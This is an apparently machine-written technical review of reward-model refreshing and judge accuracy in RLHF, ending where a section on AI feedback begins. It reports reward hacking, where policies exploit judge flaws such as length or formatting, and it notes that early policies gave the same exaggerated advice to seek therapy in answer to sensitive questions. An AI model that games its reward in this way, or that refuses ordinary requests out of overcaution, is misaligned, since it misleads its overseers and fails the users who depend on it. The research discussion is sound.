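# Training judges alongside policies: refreshed reward models, self-rewarding models and whether the judge keeps up

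## Policies, judges and what it means for a judge to keep up

Most chat and reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is the policy, and whatever scores or ranks its responses is the judge. When the scores derive from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

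In the simplest setup, developers build the judge once and keep it fixed while the policy changes. A growing number of methods update the judge too. Some retrain it on the policy's latest responses. Others use one model as both policy and judge, or update two models side by side in a single loop. Developers hope the judge will improve along with the policy, but both can also change in ways that keep scores rising while the responses get worse. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how the loop works, how a fixed judge fails, and what "better" means for a judge when the responses it scores keep changing.

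### The training loop

Most judges are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. These labels are noisy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, where chance would give 50%.

A reward model is a network that has learned from such pairs to give any response a single score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

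P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the matching loss for one pair as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). The loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a clear lead and grows steadily as the rejected response's lead increases. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This is harmless while the judge stays fixed, but once developers retrain it, a score of 3 may not mean what it did before.

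The other common judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a response in words and then give a score or name a winner, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. It works without special training, but developers can train it for the job, in which case researchers often call it a generative reward model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of judge, saying that a single number compresses many considerations and leaves the reward model prone to rely on length or formatting.

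Several algorithms use judgments to update the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard choice, draws responses from the policy, collects their scores and makes many small updates, each keeping the policy close to its previous version. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, relative to a reference model. A judge can still label fresh pairs for DPO. Experimenters also use best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

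With PPO and GRPO, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity that the policy trains on becomes

judge's score − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty contains no information about quality. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the judge was probably reliable.

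### How a frozen judge fails

The standard measurement of a fixed judge under optimization pressure comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers could not afford as many human labels as they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality, known as a gold reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then trained a policy against each smaller model and used the large one to score the policy separately.

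The judge's score went on climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, flattened out and then fell, which is the pattern known as overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two short formulas describe the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Roughly, a reflects the early gain and b the rate at which it erodes. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to N = 60,000. Larger judges and judges trained on more data did better, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000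 comparisons hardly beat chance.

In these runs, the KL penalty only had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues, who flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, found that a strong enough penalty could remove overoptimisation against a single reward model, but it significantly reduced performance. Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

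Independent noise in the judge's score is not enough to explain why the gold reward falls when it could level off. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). This fraction is always positive, so the noise makes the gain smaller but cannot turn it into a loss.

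Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses that fall outside the range of the judge's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The judge learns to prefer length, the policy learns to write longer answers, and past some point longer answers stop being better but their scores keep rising. They present this as an expectation about their curves and did not measure it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same mechanism, in which a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training set. The paper adds that reward models tend to be poorly calibrated at high scores, which is where training pushes the policy.

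A frozen judge can also fail on responses similar to those it was trained on. The policy may improve until all its responses to a prompt are good and the remaining differences between them are smaller than the noise in the judge's scores. The judge's ranking is then close to random.

The effect on training depends on the algorithm. In the simplest setting that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses, the push towards a response equals its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the scores are close together, that excess is near zero for every response and learning becomes very slow, as Razin and colleagues had shown earlier. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which scales tiny differences, mostly noise, up to normal size, and the policy learns from them.

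These two failures need different fixes. If the policy now produces text unfamiliar to the judge, the judge needs training on labels for that text. If the responses have become too similar in quality, the judge needs to detect smaller differences, and new labels help with this only when the labeller can tell the responses apart. Human annotators who agree 60 to 75% of the time on ordinary pairs will presumably agree less often on two excellent answers.

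More data for a fixed judge is a third option, and recent work suggests that it gets expensive quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible responses, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can identify nothing better than the best of those relevant to the prompt, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Allowing more KL divergence than roughly log(pM) therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the gain would require quadrupling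 the logarithm, which, leaving p aside, means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log curve with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest judge, the evidence for this curve over a plain logarithm is thin, since the two fits explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance. They used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards. Retraining a judge on responses from a policy that earlier labels have already shaped breaks that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues do not resolve that case.

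### Fixed-test accuracy and live accuracy

The usual measure of a judge is its fixed-test accuracy, which is how often it ranks pairs correctly on a test set that stays the same. For training, the relevant measure is its live accuracy, which is how often it correctly ranks responses from the current policy. One can rise while the other falls, as a small made-up example shows.

Let the judge's score be a response's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation s, independent for each response. For two responses whose qualities differ by d (a plain difference here, no longer the distance in Gao's formulas), the judge ranks them correctly with probability

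Φ(d / (1.414 × s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.414 is the square root of 2, which comes in because two noises are at work. Say the pairs in the test set differ by d = 1 and the judge starts with s = 1. It ranks 76% of them correctly. Training then cuts its noise to s = 0.8, and fixed-test accuracy rises to 81%.

Meanwhile the policy has improved and become more consistent, so two of its responses now typically differ by only 0.5. Live accuracy is 67%. It would have been 64% without the extra training, so the training helped, but the judge still fell behind. To get back to 76% on the new responses, its noise would have had to fall to 0.5. In this model, keeping up means that the judge's noise shrinks as fast as the differences it has to detect.

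By Gao's fraction, if the quality of a policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of s = 0.8, about 61% of the apparent gain from picking high-scoring responses is real. If the standard deviation of quality drops to 0.5 and the judge stays the same, the share falls to 28%.

Noise alone can lower live accuracy to 50% but no further, whereas an error that favours one kind of response can push it below 50%. Suppose the weaker of two responses has a feature, such as length, that the judge overrates by a full point. The probability of a correct ranking becomes Φ((0.5 − 1) / (1.414 × 0.8)), or 33%, and training now pushes the policy in the wrong direction. So a live accuracy that falls towards 50% suggests a judge that can no longer tell responses apart, while one below 50% points to a judge that is systematically wrong about what the policy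 has started to write. The example is generous in assuming such simple errors, which real judges rarely have, but harsh in ignoring that two responses from the same policy share a style, and errors about that style cancel out in a comparison.

Live accuracy has limitations too. Measuring it requires labeling fresh responses at every check, and the labels become less reliable as the responses get closer in quality. A drop in accuracy can also be harmless, because misranking two nearly equal responses matters little. And live accuracy covers only what the policy writes now, so it can't show how well the judge will rank what the policy writes after another thousand updates.

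Another check compares the judge's score with the gold reward over the course of training. A rising score with a flat or falling gold reward indicates overoptimisation. If the judge changes during training, scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, because every reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant. One has to recentre the scores or have a single version of the judge rescore all the responses.

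Score saturation means that most responses get scores at or near the top of the scale, or at least very close together. It is easy to spot because no labels are needed, but it is ambiguous. The judge may be at fault, or the responses may really be equally good. RewardBench 2 includes questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, on which a judge loses marks for scoring "red" far above "green".

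Joint drift is a failure that occurs only with judges that change. The policy and judge shift together, agreeing more with each other and less with true quality. Inside the training loop, this looks like success because scores rise, the gap between what the judge rewards and what the policy writes closes, and accuracy improves on labels from the judge or a closely related model. Detecting the problem requires a measurement from outside the loop.

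The gold reward may not be fully independent of the judges it checks. In the experiments above it was a 6-billion-parameter reward model for Gao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter one for both Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter one for Aouad and colleagues, and GPT-4 for the DPO study. All of these are language models or are built from them, so they may share a bias toward length or confident phrasing with the judges. Where they do, the measured gap between them is too small. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their setting might not carry over to the real world. In most of these experiments the gold model also wrote the labels, so the experiments don't measure any mismatch between those labels and what people want. Answer keys and unit tests are more reliable checks where they exist.

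### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Developers who need a judge tend to look at public benchmarks, which report fixed-test accuracy. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that this accuracy is a rather poor predictor of how a policy turns out after reinforcement learning, so the distinction between fixed and live accuracy matters in practice.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and for each prompt the judge must pick the one right response out of four. Malik and colleagues, who created the benchmark and so have an interest in it working, scored 113 reward models on it. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed model on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark scores and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

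They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, and the results differed from those for best-of-N. Reward models with poor benchmark scores produced poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on a different range of prompts. This contrast would make sense if the problem comes from updating the policy, since best-of-N only chooses among responses from a fixed one. A biased gold model is an unlikely explanation because most of their tasks have checkable answers.

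Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against 13 reward models, using a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, and correlated each reward model's accuracy with the rise in gold reward. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured accuracy on examples from the training set, so unfamiliar prompts don't explain the result. Their gold reward was another reward model, but the pattern was similar when they replaced it with a different reward model or a GPT model's verdicts.

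Part of their explanation is that ranking errors differ in their effects. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because a policy that easily produces mediocre responses may otherwise get stuck on them for a very long time. So they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking whenever the inferior responses score below the policy's current average. The adjusted measure usually predicted better, though still not well. It is also a step towards live accuracy, since its value depends on which policy the judge will train.

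In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7% on one, 87.9 and 88.5% on another, 65.2 and 65.1% on the third). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that RRM-32B often picked the right response for a wrong reason, such as the response's use of bullet points. On the first benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, against 40% for Qwen3-14B.

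Across their judges, plain accuracy correlated with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score for reaching the right verdict for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The higher figures deserve some suspicion because there were few judges. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations, graded agreement with them and was rated the judge with the soundest reasons, so the score may partly measure resemblance to Gemini. The side result about training is more convincing. Rewarding the 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on the first benchmark from 74.1 to 75.5%, but also raised its share of right answers for wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9%. A judge can therefore improve on a fixed test by learning the sort of shortcut that a policy will later amplify.

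Two further reports give similar but less detailed evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges follow individual users' wishes, compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the results of PPO. It finds rank correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, the highest for its own benchmark. All three are multiples of 1/35, as a ranking of six items would produce, so the sample was probably tiny. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of Nvidia reasoning models, reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily bring better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to lengthen the policy's responses, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

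Together, these results are decent evidence that a very bad benchmark score indicates a judge will work poorly in training, while a good score only weakly suggests it will work well. They do not show that live accuracy would be a better predictor. Malik, Shang and Lai all scored their judges on examples assembled beforehand, so their results cannot show how accuracy on the policy's own responses changed during training.

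### Where the judge's labels come from

The obvious fix for a frozen judge that falls behind is to retrain it. Retraining methods differ most in who or what supplies the new labels, but surveys tend to sort judges by form. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), for example, lists reward models for final answers and for intermediate steps, language-model judges, and signals such as a model's own certainty or the consensus among its answers. Form matters, but a reward model and a prompted judge that learn from the same labels learn the same mistakes from them.

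In the original approach, people compare responses from the latest policy each round, and the reward model learns from these comparisons. This directly addresses the problem of the reward model having to judge unfamiliar text. In a simulation that used a gold model in place of people, Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. Human comparisons are also expensive and slow, and they are eventually limited by annotators' ability to tell which of two strong responses is better.

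Another model can do the labelling instead, at a small fraction of the cost and whenever the training loop needs new labels. The judge then learns that model's blind spots as well as its strengths. If the labelling model stays fixed, the policy may eventually improve beyond what that model can judge reliably, as it would with a frozen reward model.

In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own training data by scoring the responses it writes. Some versions also train the judging by adding a meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same response and picks the better one. Because the judge and policy share weights, one can hardly lag behind the other, and the main worry is that they drift together. There are also formal limits on what a model can gain from its own judgments.

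The last source is facts that don't depend on a judge's opinion, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or the result of running a program's tests. These can train the policy directly or train the judge, which might then apply what it learned to tasks without an answer key. But Shang and colleagues point out that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests never cover everything a program might do.

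Many systems mix these sources. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria a judge uses to score a response, can come from any of them. A person may write the criteria, a stronger model may revise them as the policy changes, and an answer key may be used to choose which revisions to keep.

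## Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs

Refreshing a reward model means retraining it on newly labelled responses from the current policy. Researchers usually call doing this repeatedly iterated or online RLHF. They use "online" loosely, for anything from a new model every few weeks to an update after every batch of labels.

### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with a policy that has learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) but has had no reinforcement learning yet. Each round then has six steps:

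1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeller marks the better response in each pair.
3. Developers combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds, or drop the old ones.
4. They train a new reward model on the result, usually starting from the same pretrained model every time.
5. They choose where the policy starts, which can be the supervised model, the latest policy or a mixture.
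6. They optimise the policy against the new reward model, usually with a KL penalty, and go back to step 1.

The reward model is always one round behind the policy, because it trains on the previous policy's responses before step 6 changes the policy. Each refresh extends the range of text the reward model has trained on, but a policy that trains for long enough will produce text outside that range again.

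Step 1 is complicated by reinforcement learning's tendency to make a policy's responses more alike, since comparing two nearly identical responses teaches the reward model little. Developers can draw the two responses from different versions of the policy, or sample with more randomness.

### From Atari games to chat models

Updating the judge during training is older than chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent learned from the reward model. All three ran at once, so the comparisons reflected the agent's recent behaviour.

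They also tried collecting every comparison at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The early reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. Human error can't explain the failure, because the labels came from a program that read the true score, not from people.

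Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the training time elapsed, so each doubling of training time received about the same number of labels. This put most of the labelling early, when the reward model had the least training data, and left some for later behaviour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 in computing for an Atari run.

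Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to Anthropic's chat models because their reward models became less calibrated and less robust as scores rose. When a well-calibrated judge gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 80% of the time. They attributed the problem to a lack of data at high scores. An optimised policy writes many high-scoring responses, so comparisons of its outputs should fill the gap. Each round, they mixed these comparisons with the existing data and trained new reward models and policies. They deployed several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the responses varied.

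Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models, 70% from models that used best-of-N sampling, and 67% from the refreshed policies. The last figure is close to a live accuracy, and it is the lowest even though the judge had trained on responses of that kind. They conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart. In the previous section's noise model, accuracy would fall from 74 to 67% if the judge's noise stayed the same and the quality gap within a pair shrank by about a third. The labels may also account for some of the fall. Because all three figures describe one reward model, they can't show how much the refresh improved it.

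The evidence on policies is clearer. Bai and colleagues trained one 52-billion-parameter policy with a reward model built on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models. They trained a second policy with the same settings and number of comparisons, but split the comparisons evenly between the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the newer comparisons were more useful than the same number of older ones. Even the refreshed reward model, however, predicted larger gains than crowdworkers' ratings showed. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the shift in the policy's outputs.

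New responses also help little if labellers are asked the wrong question about them. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. The resulting data showed how the models could go wrong, but it contained no examples of sophisticated replies beyond the first turn of a conversation. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advice to seek therapy, and their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the reward model's data. More comparisons of the same kind would have done little to fill this gap in the data. Bai and colleagues trained on more helpfulness prompts as a partial fix and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

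Meta routinely refreshed its reward models while training the Llama 2 chat models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of the latest models' responses, because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly once the policy's outputs shift. Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred response was, and accuracy was lower when the responses were closer in quality. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when one response was "significantly better", 67.5% when it was "better", 60.9% when it was "slightly better", and 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

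To check for drift, Meta compared its reward model with a second one trained on public data. It found no divergence and suggested that the regular refreshes might be the reason. But Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the responses than when GPT-4 did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of GPT-4's comparisons. Meta's reward models may have favoured its policy, or GPT-4 may have favoured ChatGPT, which is also an OpenAI model.

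### A controlled test of the choices in the loop

The industrial accounts describe what developers did, usually without testing the alternatives. Wolf and colleagues tested them in a simulation on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for this kind of experiment. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Each method ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except in one case that had four seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model.

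In the first round, the policies collapsed once the KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200, and the gold reward fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold reward narrowed with every round, but the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimisation remained under every method.

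They first tested what to do with old labels. They trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 pairs, on 1,000 pairs sampled from all rounds, or on all the pairs from every round concatenated. Concatenation worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, while sampling did only slightly better than using the newest pairs. Since mixing old and new labels helped little at a fixed size, the advantage of concatenation probably comes mostly from having more data, which reached 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, so extra labels of almost any kind might have helped here.

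More labels can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models trained only on the newest pairs had the same number of labels as those in the first round and still did much better. The difference was the policy that wrote the responses. This is the study's cleanest evidence that fresh labels help, though it comes from the configuration with only four seeds. It also agrees with Bai and colleagues' comparison at equal size.

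A second choice was whether to reuse the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved results substantially and came close to concatenation by the fourth round.

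Coste and colleagues had better results from ensembles in a single round. They found no overoptimisation when best-of-N sampling used the lowest of five reward models' scores, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. But their five models learned from the same data and differed only in random seed. The older members of Wolf and colleagues' ensembles had learned from earlier policies' responses, so they reintroduce the errors the refresh was meant to correct. Taking the lowest score also requires putting the reward models on a common scale.

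The third choice, where to restart the policy, caused the most lasting damage. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The judge had improved, but these policies had lost much of their variety. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces, so a better judge helps little once good responses have become rare.

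Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that mixes the weights of two models:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous round's final policy

With η = 1 the policy continues where it stopped, and with η = 0 it always restarts from the supervised model. Intermediate values gave steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Bai and colleagues and Meta both restarted their policies, even though restarting discards progress that the policy then has to regain each round.

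Meta had a related problem with its policy's training data. Up to the third version, it selected good responses only from the previous version, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures. Keeping old data therefore seems to help the policy as well as the judge.

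### What average scores hide

Overoptimisation studies usually compare the judge's average score with the average gold reward. But a policy trains on differences between individual responses, and the highest scores matter most. Two judges can give the same average score but differ greatly in which responses, and how many, they rate as outstanding.

Wolf and colleagues therefore also compare the whole distributions of scores. They first rescale each set to mean zero and variance one, which removes the arbitrary constant and scale of each reward model. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity function k that is 1 for two equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart:

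MMD² = average k(judge, judge) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 × average k(judge, gold)

The first two terms measure how similar scores are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are between the sets. If the distributions match, the terms cancel to zero.

Suppose the gold model gives half the responses a score of −1 and the other half +1, while the judge gives 90% of them −1/3 and the remaining 10% a score of 3. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one, so the usual comparison of means and variances shows no difference. Yet the judge rates a tenth of the responses far above the rest, whereas the gold model divides them evenly into good and bad. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), a common form of the function Wolf and colleagues use, MMD² is 0.28.

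In the experiments, the MMD first fell during each round, as the policy's responses became more like those in the judge's training data. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first, as one would expect from a judge that is always one round behind. The average scores of the judge and the gold model had nearly converged by the later rounds, so they barely reflected this pattern.

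A low MMD is still weak evidence that a judge ranks well, because MMD doesn't depend on which response received which score. If the judge in the example gave +1 to every response that the gold model scored −1, and −1 to every response it scored +1, the MMD would be zero, but the judge would misrank every pair drawn from the two groups. This weakness may show in the results, where training only on the newest pairs gave a consistently low MMD in the last round but lower gold rewards than concatenation. Reporting live accuracy as well would have been useful.

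Repeatedly refreshing a reward model may never make it settle. Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition of stability from work on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if, after the policy has optimised against it, retraining on the policy's new responses gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to such a point only under strict conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, and PPO generally violates this condition. Even a stable reward model could be wrong, since stability means only that more labels of the same kind would not change it.

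The simulation is limited because its models are tiny by current standards and it used very few labels, only 1,000 a round. Its KL penalty was also just 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that Coste and colleagues found useful in a similar setup. Most of their runs never went beyond a KL divergence of 150. The collapse past a divergence of 200 therefore resembles a stress test more than a normal training run.

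The labeller matters more, because the gold model's labels are always consistent, however close two responses are, while people get tired and contradict themselves. The simulation therefore probably overstates what later rounds would gain from human labels. But a 70-million-parameter judge has little capacity to learn from fresh labels, and larger judges might benefit more.

### How often to refresh, and what it costs

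The largest recent comparison of refresh schedules is in Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which used a policy and reward models with about 9 billion parameters each and up to 200,000 labelled pairs. The labels came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. This simulated labeller is more realistic than Wolf and colleagues' in one respect, because it picks each winner at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so its labels for close pairs are often inconsistent.

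They compared four methods:

- Offline training collects all the labels on the supervised model's responses and never refreshes.
- Periodic training refreshes after every 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels, and retrains both the reward model and the policy from the start on everything collected so far.
- Online training adjusts both models after every batch of 64 and never restarts.
- The last method is online training that also chooses which pairs to label.

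The last method adds 100 small output networks to the reward model. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the labeller receives the pair for which these networks' predictions differ most. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment, "positive" and "Neutral." were a more informative pair than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which was uninformative. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used the same idea with three networks and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

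All three alternatives beat offline training by a wide margin. The last did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training on 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold advantage at a million labels. That projection deserves little weight because it relies on extending a fitted curve for offline training to a billion labels, about 5,000 times more than they had.

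More frequent refreshing explains only part of the impressive tenfold gain, and it is hard to tell how much. The online methods also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while offline and periodic training use random pairs. The headline comparison leaves out the periodic method, which had not yet reached its first refresh at 20,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues measure win rates with the same simulator that supplied the labels, and they report no accuracy figures for the reward model. The results therefore show that the policy improved faster as measured by the simulator, but not whether the reward model kept up with the policy. The paper also omits details needed to reproduce the work.

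In one of their side results, keeping the judge current was evidently not enough to keep training stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even with a reward model that learned from every new batch. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance. The policy's update originally made a response more or less likely according to the judge's estimated probability that it beats the other response, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this number prevented the collapse. A likely reason is that making a response less likely shifts probability to other text, which may be worse, and the constant makes the increases slightly stronger.

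Commercial refreshes tend to be much slower. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's models for social chat between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. For each version, Meta collected conversations with the latest model, had annotators compare responses, and trained new reward models starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis to keep the reward models from relying on these. One reward model scored responses during training, and a second, which compared two responses directly, helped with evaluation. A policy that had only exploited the first would be less likely to be preferred by both.

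Meta also tested these models with real users, which simulations don't do. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement over the model they were compared with, by up to 19.4% on one measure. But engagement was Meta's chosen target, and it is a doubtful measure of quality. Nie and colleagues also changed the data, the reward models and the policy together, so we can't tell from the trials how much the refreshed judges contributed.

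The computation needed to retrain a reward model depends on how developers treat old data. If every round adds the same number of labels and retrains on all of them, total reward-model training grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Four rounds process ten batches of labels instead of four, and eight rounds process 36 instead of eight. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) addresses this growth in theory with a reward model trained in one pass over the data. It lists an earlier online method whose computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of rounds and whose storage grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

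Asghari and colleagues' small updates avoid the same drawback in practice. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that old labels are worth keeping. Wolf and colleagues restarted their reward models every round, so the models lost whatever they had learned from the discarded labels, whereas a model that continues from its current weights retains at least some of it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing a response. These change as the policy trains, even for the same response, so the reward model can adapt to the policy as well as to the text. In a case study, the hidden states for overoptimised responses differed markedly from those for normal ones, which suggests they are useful for detecting overoptimisation. Using them also ties the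 reward model more closely to the policy, which makes outside checks more important.

Human labels remain the harder cost to reduce. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues typically took three to five seconds to compare clips. The examples in Meta's Llama 2 data averaged about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, which take minutes to read carefully. For responses too complex for people to compare unaided, Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could write the reasons for preferring one and a person could check them.

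## Reward models trained on AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the labelling instead of people. The rest of the loop can stay the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one.

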